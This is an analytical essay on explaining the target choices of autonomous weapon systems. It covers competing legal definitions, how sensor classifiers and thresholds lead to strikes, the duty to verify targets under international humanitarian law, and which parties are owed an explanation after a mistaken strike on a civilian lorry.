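# Explaining the Target Choices of Autonomous Weapons

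## What autonomous weapons are and why their choices are hard to explain

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. Its users decide beforehand what kind of target it should attack, and usually where and for how long. Its sensors and software determine which particular target it hits. Such weapons have existed for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service with the US Navy in 1980, searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires without crew input during the engagement. Sari (2026) writes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that armed forces have so far used these systems mostly against missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, expects that to change as machine learning (software that derives its rules from examples)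 lets weapons recognise more kinds of target in busier surroundings.

It is easy to explain why a Phalanx fired at a missile heading for its ship. A weapon's choice of one truck out of the traffic on a road is harder to explain, because it may depend on a calculation that neither the commander nor the weapon's designers can put into words.

### Three definitions

The US Defense Department's policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 and was last updated in January 2023. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the directive's definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so the Phalanx counts even though a sailor can stop it. According to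 the Congressional Research Service (2026), the directive's definitions rest mainly on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets rather than on how advanced the technology is.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect people in armed conflict, defines autonomous weapons in almost the same words and explains how they work. In its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), "without human intervention" means that once a person has activated the weapon, its sensor readings (of heat, shape, movement, weight, sound and so on) trigger the use of force when they fit a *target profile*, a stored description of a kind of target. The user therefore cannot know in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where. Landmines meet this description, as do some loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area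 until they detect something to attack), and neither needs artificial intelligence.

The United Nations wording comes from a Group of Governmental Experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting particular kinds of arms. On 4 September 2026 the group agreed by consensus to define a *lethal* autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The definition is not yet law. In November 2026 the treaty's members agreed only to open a path towards an international agreement, as AFP reported in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

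All three definitions agree that no person picks the individual target after activation, which is the point that matters most for explanation. Read literally, the UN text excludes weapons that could only destroy equipment, while the American and Red Cross definitions include them. The UN text is also less strict about what counts as part of the weapon. Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on the blog EJIL: Talk!, describes a network in which one machine spots a candidate target, another confirms it and a third fires, with the roles changing as circumstances do. Sari's legal concern is that equipment that is not itself a weapon might have to count as part of one simply because it could feed information into an attack. The loose boundary also complicates any explanation, since the reasons for a single strike may be spread across several machines that worked together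 only for that strike.

### Guided missiles and targeting software

A pilot who picks out a particular tank and fires a missile at it has chosen the target, even if a good deal of software keeps the missile on course. For that reason, the ICRC excludes "locking on" to a pre-defined target from its definition of autonomous weapons, and the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* uses a separate term, *semi-autonomous*, for weapons meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. But a missile that flies to an area and then searches for any tank it can detect is an autonomous weapon, and the directive explicitly covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically.

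In a 2019 paper for Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons policy, Richard Moyes drew a useful distinction between two kinds of weapon. Some apply force to a "where and when": a commander has judged that the target is at a certain place at a certain time, and the shell goes there. Others apply force to a "what", wherever and whenever their sensors detect it. The commander can explain why a shell hit a particular building, but with the second kind of weapon can explain only why it was set to detect buildings of that kind.

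Decision-support systems recommend or rank targets for people to decide on but, unlike autonomous weapons, apply no force themselves. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compares the two. Armed forces use decision-support systems through most of the targeting process, from drawing up lists of targets onwards, whereas an autonomous weapon comes in only when the mission is under way. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a bus can attack it at once, while someone has to act on a decision-support system's mistake before it causes harm.

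How much protection that extra person gives depends on what the person does. Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, writes in *Targeting in the Black Box* (Lieber Institute, 2024) that Israeli officials credited a system called Habsora ("the Gospel") with raising the number of targets they could identify in Gaza from 50 a year to more than 100 a day. One officer reviewing a hundred targets in a ten-hour day would have six minutes for each. Blanchard and Bruun warn that people may come to passively approve whatever the software recommends. The two kinds of system would then be hard to tell apart in practice.

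In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue for a broader definition. They would count software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines what to strike as an autonomous weapon in itself, because it selects and engages targets in the US directive's sense. They hope to influence the directive's next version, which a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered within 90 days. Their argument seems right for software that nobody checks, though the UN phrase about components operating together probably covers that case already. But while a person must still approve each strike, someone can ask the software's users for reasons before anyone gets hurt. With an autonomous weapon this is not possible, so people have to understand its choices either in general terms before activation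 or after the strike.

### From sensor reading to strike

According to Article 36, every weapon of this kind follows the same sequence: a sensor produces data, a machine analyses it, and the weapon applies force if the analysis meets certain conditions. An anti-personnel mine is about the simplest case. A common type uses a spring as its sensor, and its target profile is any weight above 10 kilograms. Other weapons have target profiles based on the heat and shape of a vehicle, the sound of a ship or the radar signature of a missile.

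These traits are *proxy features*. The sensor measures them because it usually cannot measure the fact that makes a target lawful. The mine's designers meant it for enemy soldiers, but most children also weigh more than 10 kilograms and can set it off. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that responds to engine heat. A commander may intend it for enemy armoured vehicles, but any civilian cars on the same road also fit the target profile.

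The comparison takes more steps when a weapon has a learned classifier, which is software that sorts what the sensors detect into categories. Suppose a loitering munition is searching for armoured vehicles with an infrared camera.

1. The camera captures an image, and the software marks off a warm patch on the road as a candidate.
2. The software turns that patch into a long list of numbers that capture such things as edges, proportions and the pattern of heat.
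3. The classifier, which engineers have trained on many labelled images, combines the numbers into a *confidence score* for the category "armoured vehicle". Say the score is 0.93.
4. The software compares the score with a *threshold*, the lowest score at which the system treats an object as a target. If the threshold is 0.90, the object passes. If it is 0.95, the munition flies on.
5. If the remaining conditions hold, for instance that the object is inside the permitted area, the munition attacks.

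A classifier's score of 0.93 does not necessarily mean it has a 93 per cent chance of being right. The score also concerns only the object's category, so an armoured ambulance, or a vehicle whose crew is trying to surrender, could score as high as a tank.

Anyone can look up the mine's trigger weight, but the classifier contains no written definition of an armoured vehicle. It contains only a very large set of numbers that training adjusted until the outputs were mostly right.

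### Three rules of law

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in war. Three of its rules bear on every choice of target:

- **Distinction:** attackers may direct force only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A civilian loses this protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities.
- **Proportionality:** attackers must hold back if the civilian harm they expect to cause incidentally would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
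- **Precautions in attack:** attackers must take constant care to spare civilians. This includes doing everything feasible to verify that the target is one they may lawfully attack.

Sullivan argues that all three rules implicitly require explanation. A US Navy handbook tells combatants to make an "honest determination", on the available facts, of whether a civilian is taking part in hostilities, which is hard to do when they lack the relevant facts. It is also hard for a commander to weigh civilian harm against military advantage without knowing how the machine weighed them, or to verify a target without knowing what information led to its selection.

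This argument fits decision-support systems best, because a commander can examine their output before a strike, which nobody does with an autonomous weapon. The ICRC therefore says that commanders must assess in advance every strike the weapon might carry out, across the whole area and period in which it is active. It also argues that if a weapon works so opaquely that its user cannot understand, predict or explain its output, the user lacks control over its effects, and the weapon may be indiscriminate by nature. The law already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, but the ICRC's view that opacity alone can make a weapon indiscriminate is not settled.

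### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Understanding, predicting and explaining are different things, but official texts tend to combine them. NATO's first strategy on artificial intelligence made "Explainability and Traceability" a single principle and described it partly with the word "transparent". The UN experts' draft of July 2026 instead listed predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability as separate requirements, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

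*Transparency* is openness about a system's design, data and code. *Explainability* is the degree to which people can get understandable reasons for its outputs. A transparent system can still be unexplained. A manufacturer could give an inspector every line of code and every number inside a classifier, and the inspector might still be unable to say why the classifier marked a particular truck. Sullivan makes a related criticism of the Political Declaration on military artificial intelligence that the United States led in 2023. The declaration calls for data sources, design procedures and documentation to be "transparent and auditable", which covers what goes into a model but not the model itself.

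*Predictability* is the degree to which users can foresee what a system will do in given conditions. A system can be explainable without being predictable. A landmine explodes when something heavy enough presses on its spring, but nobody can say beforehand who will step on it or when. Conversely, testers may run a classifier on a hundred thousand images and learn quite precisely how often it errs in similar conditions, without finding out what in the images it responds to.

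*Traceability* is the ability to reconstruct which data, settings and decisions led to an output. The mine has none because it keeps no record, while a drone that stores its camera images, software version, threshold and scores is highly traceable. Investigators could run a stored image through the same software and get the same score without learning why it was high.

### Where the opacity comes from

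Sullivan borrows a distinction from computer science between three kinds of opacity. The most familiar is intentional concealment. Armed forces classify how their targeting systems work, and Sullivan thinks they should. The second is lack of expertise. If an army published everything, few members of the public could understand it, and many officers may well not understand it either. The third is a mismatch between learned models and human thinking. Neural networks, the models behind most recent progress in artificial intelligence, contain millions and sometimes billions of adjustable numbers, and a single output can take millions of operations. The patterns they learn need not correspond to anything a person would recognise as a reason.

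A security clearance gets an investigator past secrecy, and a competent engineer can supply missing expertise. Neither helps much with the mismatch, which remains even for the people who built the model. Sullivan therefore considers it the greatest of the three difficulties and quotes a scholar who says such models are unintelligible "no matter how much knowledge we possess" of mathematics or computing.

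That goes too far, or at least claims more than anyone has shown. A computer can record and repeat every step of the calculation from data to prediction, although Sullivan also calls tracing that path functionally impossible. But the record consists of millions of multiplications, and reading it would not tell anyone why the truck looked like a tank. Researchers have methods of varying trustworthiness for extracting partial reasons from neural networks. The mismatch is also a problem only for weapons that use learned models. A weapon that matches radar echoes against a short table of signatures may be opaque only because the table is secret.

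Suppose the munition with the infrared camera scores a truck 0.93 as an armoured vehicle and attacks it. An engineer can truthfully report that the score exceeded the threshold of 0.90. The driver's family, a military lawyer, or the officer deciding whether to launch another munition tomorrow would learn almost nothing from that. They might want to know what in the image raised the score, who chose the threshold, or what the commander knew about civilian traffic on that road. How much of this must an account include to adequately explain why the weapon attacked the truck?

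## What selecting a target consists of

Suppose an enemy unit is firing rockets from truck-mounted launchers, which drive off after every salvo. A commander sends a loitering munition to search twenty square kilometres of farmland for the launchers. Half an hour later, its classifier gives an object on a country road a score of 0.93 as a "mobile rocket launcher". The threshold is 0.90, so the munition dives and hits the object, which is a civilian lorry carrying drainage pipes.

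The contrast between launcher and lorry comes from Sari, though the details here are made up. On Sari's analysis, the lorry's score passing the threshold was only the end of a longer selection process. People had already decided that rocket launchers were worth attacking, that the law allowed it, that this farmland was the place to look, and that 0.90 was a high enough score. An explanation that begins with the score omits these decisions.

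### A series of filters

NATO chooses targets through a procedure called the *joint targeting cycle*. For targets that planners know about in advance, Sari describes the cycle as a series of filters that each remove some candidates.

1. Political leaders and commanders give *guidance*. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, decides which sets of targets planners may consider at all, and the commander sets out what the attacks should achieve.
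2. In *discovery*, analysts use sensors and other intelligence to locate and identify things of interest.
3. In *development*, they build up a folder on each candidate, covering what it is, where it is and what it does for the enemy. Legal advisers take part, and a separate quality check tests how accurate and recent the intelligence is.
4. At *validation*, reviewers decide whether the candidate is a lawful military objective and whether an attack would comply with the force's rules of engagement. They may instead put it on a restricted list or a no-strike list.
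5. Staff then nominate and rank the validated targets and estimate the likely civilian harm. The joint force commander gives final *approval* to a prioritised list, which serves as an order to attack.
6. Immediately before the attack, the crew makes a *positive identification*. By eye or with electronic equipment, they confirm that the thing in front of them is the target that the reviewers validated.

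Many of these filters have nothing to do with law. Planners may drop a lawful target because it matters little to the enemy, because they have no suitable weapon for it, or because attacking it would undermine the alliance's public messaging. A target's lawfulness therefore explains why the attacker was permitted to strike it, but not why the attacker picked it over other lawful targets.

Software now helps at every stage, but according to Sari no existing system runs the whole process. The best-known candidate is the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition that forces in Libya reportedly used against retreating fighters in March 2020. A UN panel of experts credited it with a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari points out that even if the panel was right, its account does not establish that the drone carried out development, quality control or validation on board. A weapon in flight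 has much less data and computing power than a headquarters, so it is likely to do only the last few stages, such as searching an area and comparing what it finds with a stored profile.

### Targets that appear suddenly

NATO has a compressed procedure, *dynamic targeting*, for targets that need an immediate response, such as a launcher that moves after every salvo and would be gone before a validation board could review it. Some are targets that planners knew about but could not locate, or had identified but not selected. Others are unexpected. The steps in dynamic targeting are find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess.

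*Find* means discovering the object, and *fix* means gathering the information that would otherwise go into a folder. *Track* means keeping the object under continuous observation so that nobody confuses it with another one. At the step confusingly named *target*, the officer with authority over the engagement considers the likely civilian harm and the rules of engagement, then approves or refuses the attack. The last two steps follow the strike. A single team may go through everything up to the strike in quick succession, but Sari stresses that the team applies the same kinds of criteria as in the longer process.

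After launch, an autonomous weapon follows a process much closer to this short version than to the long one, but approval differs in an important way. In ordinary dynamic targeting, an officer approves an attack on a particular object that someone has already found. In the lorry case, the commander approved attacks on rocket launchers in general before the munition had found anything, and a match was then enough for the software to proceed without further approval.

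The UN expert group made the same distinction. At its September 2026 session, according to a UN transcript, the chair recorded a shared understanding of what it means for people to determine a "specific group of targets". The phrase covers a particular formation that the attackers have themselves identified, and a weapon sent against such a formation falls outside the experts' definition of an autonomous weapon. If people choose only a category and the system selects which objects in it to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous. For example, the battery that fired from a particular orchard at dawn would be a specific group, whereas rocket launchers in a stretch of farmland would be a category.

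### The four parts of verification

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, imposes a duty to verify targets on those who plan or decide upon an attack. They must check that a target is a military objective and that no other rule of the treaty protects it, but the article does not specify how. Sari identifies four parts of this duty.

The attacker must first gather information about the possible target and the wider situation. An official commentary on the 1973 draft mentioned land and air reconnaissance, and ruled out attacking without any information about whether a military objective existed or where it was.

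The attacker must also assess how reliable that information is. The US Defense Department's list of feasible precautions begins with a review of the information's accuracy and reliability, and an expert manual on air and missile warfare tells attackers to allow for enemy disinformation.

Legal characterization is the only part the article spells out. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks and warships generally qualify by their nature, and a hotel can qualify by its use while troops are living in it.

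The last part, which Sari calls *individuation*, is confirming that the object about to be hit is the same one the attacker has investigated and characterized.

These parts correspond fairly closely to stages of the targeting cycle. Discovery and development supply the information, quality control tests it, validation supplies the legal characterization, and positive identification supplies the individuation. No single stage therefore fulfills the duty. Even validation, where reviewers formally decide that a target is lawful, is not enough on its own, because the reviewers are judging a folder at headquarters, possibly weeks before anyone fires.

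The duty also requires effort rather than a particular result. The states that negotiated the treaty rejected wording that would have obliged attackers to *ensure* that their targets were military objectives, because they thought it unrealistic. National manuals differ on how certain an attacker must be. A wrecked lorry therefore does not in itself prove that anyone broke this rule. To find out whether someone did, an investigator has to know what people did to check the target and what they relied on the weapon to check.

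### Why the object matters and not just its category

Mobile rocket launchers are well established as military objectives by nature. As Sari observes, knowing this does not establish whether an object a sensor has just detected is a launcher or a lorry. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) gives a shorter version of the argument. The duty of verification concerns what the detected object is.

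The treaty's wording supports this reading, since it requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked". Its history also supports it. In draft rules published in 1958, the Red Cross had already set two separate requirements: the target had to belong to a category of recognised military importance, and the attacker had to have "duly identified" it.

Courts have reasoned in the same way. In the *Strugar* case, over the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the judges required more than an assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. They looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In *Dragomir Milošević*, appeal judges at the same tribunal refused to treat attacks as lawful just because they took place in a certain kind of zone. They asked who the attackers had targeted in each incident.

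An object can also stop being a lawful target. The British military manual gives the example of a headquarters whose formation has moved elsewhere, and therefore instructs commanders to review target lists constantly. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, putting a target on an approved list does not end the duty to check that it is lawful.

All these authorities had human attackers in mind. They make a strong case that someone or something must check the individual object, but do not settle whether a machine may do it.

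### Harpy and SPICE-250

Sari uses two Israeli weapons as models for how people and machines might share the four parts.

The Harpy, from Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition that destroys air-defence radars. Its operators can launch it without knowing where any radar is. It flies to an area they have chosen, circles and searches for radar emissions. When it detects a signal, it compares it with a stored library of hostile radar signatures and dives on the source if it finds a match. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy breaks off its attack.

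Rafael's SPICE-250 is a guided munition with a camera and software trained to recognise certain types of target. In standard use it barely counts as an autonomous weapon, because the pilot picks a target type and assigns a particular target to each munition. But according to the manufacturer, the user's policy determines whether it may attack something else when it cannot find its assigned target. Sari therefore imagines a more ambitious use, in which operators send a weapon of this type to look for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions they do not know. The weapon finds candidates, classifies them, ranks those that qualify, divides the attack among them and tracks each chosen object until it strikes.

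| Part of verification | Harpy | SPICE-250-type weapon in Sari's model |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the library of signatures; the weapon detects emissions in the area | People prepare the target profiles; the weapon searches the area with its camera |
| Assessing reliability | People set how good a match must be; the weapon compares the signal with the library | People set the score required; the weapon scores each object against learned features |
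| Legal characterization | People, before launch | People, before launch |
| Confirming the individual object | The weapon, which attacks as soon as it has a match | The weapon, which must also keep track of the object until it strikes |

The division is formally the same in both columns, but the SPICE-type weapon does considerably more than the Harpy. A hostile radar emission is what puts an object in the Harpy's target category, so little is left to decide once the weapon has matched the signal. A camera has no such direct sign, so the SPICE-type weapon relies on proxy features, and its confirmation is only as reliable as the link between how an object looks and what it is.

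Some weapons also have to track a target after identifying it. The Harpy attacks as soon as it has confirmed a match, but the SPICE-type weapon has to follow its object for a while. If a launcher drove behind a row of trees and a lorry came out at the other end, the software might carry the launcher's identification over to the lorry. The Norwegian manual addresses a similar danger in planned attacks on people by requiring the attacker to identify a person again after losing sight of them.

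Sari also worries about the word "learn". If the software learns only before launch, people can still approve the profile it will use. But if it kept adjusting the profile or the threshold by itself after launch, it would be changing what counts as a target, and it would be harder to tell whether it was applying a human decision or making a new one.

The entry for reliability seems to overstate what the machines do. Comparing a signal with a library measures how closely the two match, but it does not show that the signal is genuine, and a decoy transmitting a copied signature could match very well. Quality control at a headquarters is supposed to catch such deception, and Sari accepts elsewhere that this work is hard to automate because it depends on judging how credible a source is. Some of the reliability assessment may therefore not happen after launch, unless the people who built the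 profile allowed for decoys.

### Two questions for any account

The lorry case involves a SPICE-type munition. A full explanation of what it did has to cover both why it was attacking rocket launchers and why it attacked this lorry.

People made the first choice, before launch. It can be explained by the commander's aims, the legal review, the intelligence about the enemy unit and the decision to search that farmland, and the people involved can answer questions about all of these. The software made the second choice. Explaining it requires establishing what the camera recorded, how the classifier got from the image to 0.93, and whether the munition tracked the same vehicle throughout. If several objects qualified, the explanation must also include why the software ranked this one first. That can matter legally, because Article 57(3) requires attackers who can choose between targets of similar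 military value to pick the one likely to endanger civilians least.

Human decisions are also part of the answer to the second question, since somebody set the threshold at 0.90 and approved the profile. But nobody applied either of them to this lorry, and questioning the commander will not reveal why it scored as high as it did.

The two questions are separate because either can have a bad answer while the other has a good one. In the lorry case, the category was sound and the recognition failed. The ICRC describes nearly the reverse. Enemy soldiers have taken over some utility trucks, and an attacker sets a weapon to strike trucks of that shape. Civilians are fleeing in similar trucks, and the weapon hits one. Its software may have recognised the shape perfectly. The mistake was choosing targets by shape, which could not distinguish the soldiers' trucks from the civilians', so a better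 classifier would not have helped.

### Can a commander finish verifying before launch?

Sari concludes that if the legal duty includes confirming the individual object, and only the weapon can do this, nobody can complete verification before activating the weapon. The ICRC holds that all the legal assessments must be made before activation.

The ICRC reasons that the law addresses people, who must determine whether their attacks are lawful, remain accountable for the answer, and cannot pass that determination to a machine. Since nobody intervenes after an autonomous weapon has been switched on, they have to make it beforehand. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that began at activation, and compares this with the law on landmines, several of whose rules apply from the moment someone lays the mine. It wants commanders to assess every possible strike in advance. On farmland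 with a public road, they would have to rule out lorries before launch, for instance by searching a smaller area for a shorter time, or not launch. The ICRC also wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature, because their status is less likely to change between launch and strike.

The ICRC allows machines to do technical tasks and reserves legal ones for people, but Sari argues that verification does not divide so neatly. A weapon that collects sensor data and matches it to a required level of confidence is already carrying out parts of the legal duty. Another of Sari's objections is that there is no particular object to classify when the weapon is activated. If people had to make every legal determination before launch, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, because they cannot classify the target until afterwards. Some scholars accept that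 conclusion, but the ICRC does not, since it proposes to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest.

In the Lieber Institute article, Sari adds an argument based on the Red Cross's (ICRC's) own paper. The ICRC insists that attackers keep collecting and analysing information up to the launch of an attack and, as far as feasible, while it is under way. It also quotes with approval a warning that classifying objects in advance "would negate the obligation to continually validate the nature of a proposed target". Sari argues that if the attack starts at activation, checking must continue after that, and that a weapon that selects its own targets does this checking itself.

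Sari is plainly right that nobody can inspect an object that has not turned up yet, but the charge that the ICRC's view would outlaw every autonomous weapon looks too strong. A commander who has good reason to think that only enemy launchers could trigger the weapon also has good reason to think that whatever object does trigger it will be an enemy launcher. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that responds to the signature of one type of enemy submarine and that a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger. Advance verification may be realistic there, but it is not around a farm road, where the ICRC's position would rule out the launch, as it is meant to. The machine does not have to do the continued checking alone, because the ICRC also calls for human supervisors who can switch the weapon off.

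There is also a difficulty with Sari's models, in which people complete the legal characterization before launch and leave only the rest to the weapon. The definition of a military objective depends on the circumstances at the time of the attack. A launcher that the enemy abandoned as a wreck yesterday still looks like a launcher, but destroying it may no longer offer any military advantage. This problem will not arise often for military objectives by nature, but it could arise every hour for a requisitioned lorry, and the software would need to track much more than the vehicle's identity.

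The law has not settled the matter. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute also titled *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, note that Additional Protocol I defines an attack without specifying when one begins. An attack with a mine might begin when a soldier lays it, or only when someone comes near enough to be endangered. They find that governments and experts disagree about automating legal evaluations. Some treat it as a technical problem that better machines might solve, while others hold that people must make these judgements however good the machines become. Both groups expect the user to foresee whether the weapon could have unlawful effects.

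The UN expert group's June 2026 draft called for "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari explains that this could mean either that a person must answer for the assessment or that a person must carry out every part of it.

The two sides are closer on what a commander should do when a human check is possible. Sari accepts that if people can verify a target more reliably than the machine can, the duty to do everything feasible requires them to take part, other things being equal, unless the disadvantage to the attacker from the delay would far outweigh the protection the check would provide. The ICRC is stricter, and says that using an autonomous weapon is no excuse for skipping a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. If the munition had a video link and an operator could have seen the drainage pipes by looking for a few seconds, the ICRC would probably fault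 the commander for not arranging that check. Sari would first ask whether a real launcher could have escaped in the meantime.

If verification continues after launch, so does the assessment of proportionality, because nobody can weigh the civilian harm from a strike without knowing where it will land. Sari sees three ways to handle this. The weapon can send its sensor data back to a person who decides, which slows the process down. It can make the assessment itself, which is widely thought to be beyond current systems. Or its designers can program it to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property. The third option might protect a farmhouse beside a launcher, but it would not have protected the lorry driver, because the software had already classified the lorry as the target.

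Even the more permissive view limits what a commander may leave to the weapon. The Lieber Institute article would allow people to delegate a verification task only if the operator can anticipate how the system will perform it and account for its performance afterwards. Under the Red Cross approach, the commander in the lorry case would have to explain why no lorry was expected to trigger the munition. Under Sari's, the commander could admit that lorries were likely, but would have to explain why it was reasonable to rely on the classifier to tell them from launchers.

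## Who is owed an explanation, and what may stay secret

When an autonomous weapon strikes a lorry, the driver's family, the officer planning the next launch and the lawyer who approved the weapon may all want an explanation. They need different amounts of detail at different times, and only some of them have a legal right to an explanation.

| Recipient | Purpose | When | Detail needed | Basis of the claim |
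|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons reviewer | To decide whether, and on what conditions, the force may use the weapon | Before fielding and after significant changes | Design, training data, test results, known failures | Legal in states bound by Article 36 |
| Commander | To judge whether a particular attack would be lawful | Before launch | What can trigger the weapon, and when it errs | Legal, through the duty to take precautions |
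| Operator | To notice a mistake in time to stop it | During the attack | What the weapon is about to hit | Legal only indirectly |
| Investigator or court | To establish what happened and who is responsible | After the strike | The full record of that strike | Legal, under powers that vary by country |
| People harmed and their families | To learn what happened and seek redress | After the strike | A truthful account in ordinary language | Mainly moral |
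| Other states | To judge whether they can trust the attacker's safeguards | Mostly in peacetime | Review procedures and policies | Legal for procedures, otherwise voluntary |
| The attacking state's public | To hold its government to account | Regularly | Rules, error rates, civilian deaths | Depends on national law |

### The weapons reviewer

The official who reviews the legality of a state's new weapons has the clearest legal claim to an explanation. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

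The treaty leaves the method to each state. The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006) recommends giving reviewers the power to demand information and order tests. A state that buys a weapon must make its own assessment rather than rely on the opinion of the manufacturer or another government. Reviewers can approve a weapon subject to conditions, which then go into the rules of engagement. The munition that hit the lorry, for example, might have been approved on the condition that it be kept away from public roads.

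Article 36 does not mention explanations, but the reviewer is owed one because it is hard to foresee a weapon's effects without some understanding of the weapon. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) considers a system that tests show to be very good at telling combatants from civilians, for reasons nobody can explain. Buchan writes that its compliance with the law "may be more luck than judgement". Technical experts therefore have to satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may limit it to defensive use, to stable surroundings or to direct human control, or may reject it. "Luck" seems too strong a word for a result that holds up across thousands of varied tests, but the reviewer also has to judge whether it will hold up in untested conditions, and an explanation would help.

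Reviewers may struggle to get an explanation. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, point out that private developers hold much of the necessary information and may withhold it as a trade secret, while the duty to review stays with the state. Developers also keep retraining and updating their software, and it is unclear how large a change should trigger another review. Buchan would require one only after a material change. An analysis from GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, calls reviews before deployment "meaningless" for systems that evolve unpredictably in use. That may be true of a weapon that keeps learning in the field, but it does not apply to one whose software stays fixed after approval. The December 2025 draft of the UN expert group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) would have states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission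 parameters without human intervention.

Additional Protocol I has more than 170 parties, but the United States is not one of them. It reviews new weapons as a matter of policy and denies that customary law requires this. Goussac and Liivoja find a broader legal basis in the Geneva Conventions, under which states undertake to respect humanitarian law and ensure respect for it. A state that fields a weapon without checking whether it can be used lawfully has hardly done that. The lack of reviews in practice is a bigger problem than legal theory. According to a 2019 estimate that Buchan cites, fewer than 20 countries were known to carry them out, so many armed forces may have no reviewer to ask for an explanation.

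### Commanders, operators and investigators

The reviewer should share what the review finds with the commander. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle armed with a machine gun. It distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse when driving fast over rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can turn those results into a checklist for commanders, who need it to meet their own duty to take precautions.

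Whether a checklist is enough is disputed. Sullivan thinks commanders need to know more about how the machine reasons. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) quotes an Israeli colonel who was sometimes "satisfied with traceability, not explainability", and wanted to follow the critical parts of the process without knowing what every artificial neuron was doing. According to a UN transcript, one delegation at the 2026 talks suggested that a system should be explainable enough "to inform the human judgment" that lawful use requires. This standard is vague, but it usefully ties the amount of detail to the decision the commander has to make.

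An operator watching a weapon in flight has much less time. Marijan borrows the US National Academies' distinction between *display transparency*, a real-time view of what a system is doing, and *explainability*, an account afterwards of why it did it. With four seconds left to call off the munition, a clear picture of the lorry is far more useful than an analysis of its score. Operators have no personal legal right to either. But Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, and an operator who cannot see the target is unlikely to notice. The UN draft says states "should" provide understandable interfaces and proper training.

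Investigators and courts need the most detail about any single strike and can spend months on it. Their claim to an explanation comes from the state's duty to investigate suspected violations and from any powers national law gives them to demand evidence. Marijan thinks they need some explanation of the system's behaviour to tell a malfunction from a human failing.

### What the law gives the people harmed

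No treaty gives people injured by a strike, or the families of those it kills, a right to be told why the weapon chose its target. Under the law of armed conflict, Article 57(2)(c) requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it, but the warning need not include reasons. Article 32 recognises that families have a right to know the fate of their relatives, which is mainly about tracing the missing and the dead. Article 91 makes a state liable to pay compensation for violations, though national courts have mostly read this as compensation owed to other states, not to individuals.

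Human rights law goes further. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights obliges states to provide an effective remedy to anyone whose rights they violate. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, wrote in a 2018 comment on the right to life that states at war should in general disclose their criteria for lethal attacks, how they identify targets and the legal basis for specific attacks. Such disclosure would give the driver's family much of what they want, but the committee's comments do not bind states. The committee also links the right to life to legal reviews of new weapons (the journal *JUSTICE*, 2026).

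Lawyers also speak of a right to the truth about serious violations. The UN General Assembly's 2005 principles on remedies include public disclosure of the truth, but they are not binding. A separate treaty makes the right binding for victims of enforced disappearance, meaning people whom a state has seized and whose fate it conceals. That treaty does not cover someone killed in a munition strike.

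War weakens all these claims. The United States has long maintained that the covenant does not apply outside US territory. In *Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state generally has no jurisdiction over people caught in active fighting during an international war on foreign soil, although it still found that Russia had a duty to investigate. The covenant forbids "arbitrary" killing, but the International Court of Justice said in 1996 that the law of armed conflict determines whether a killing in war is arbitrary. If the strike complied with that law, the covenant offers the family no remedy for it. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) argues that human rights law might take priority on concerns that the drafters of the law of war did not anticipate. The concern it has in view is human control of weapons, and a right to information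 would need a further argument.

If the strike was a reasonable mistake, it may have been lawful, and the driver's family may have no claim to a remedy. But they cannot tell whether it was reasonable without records that the military holds.

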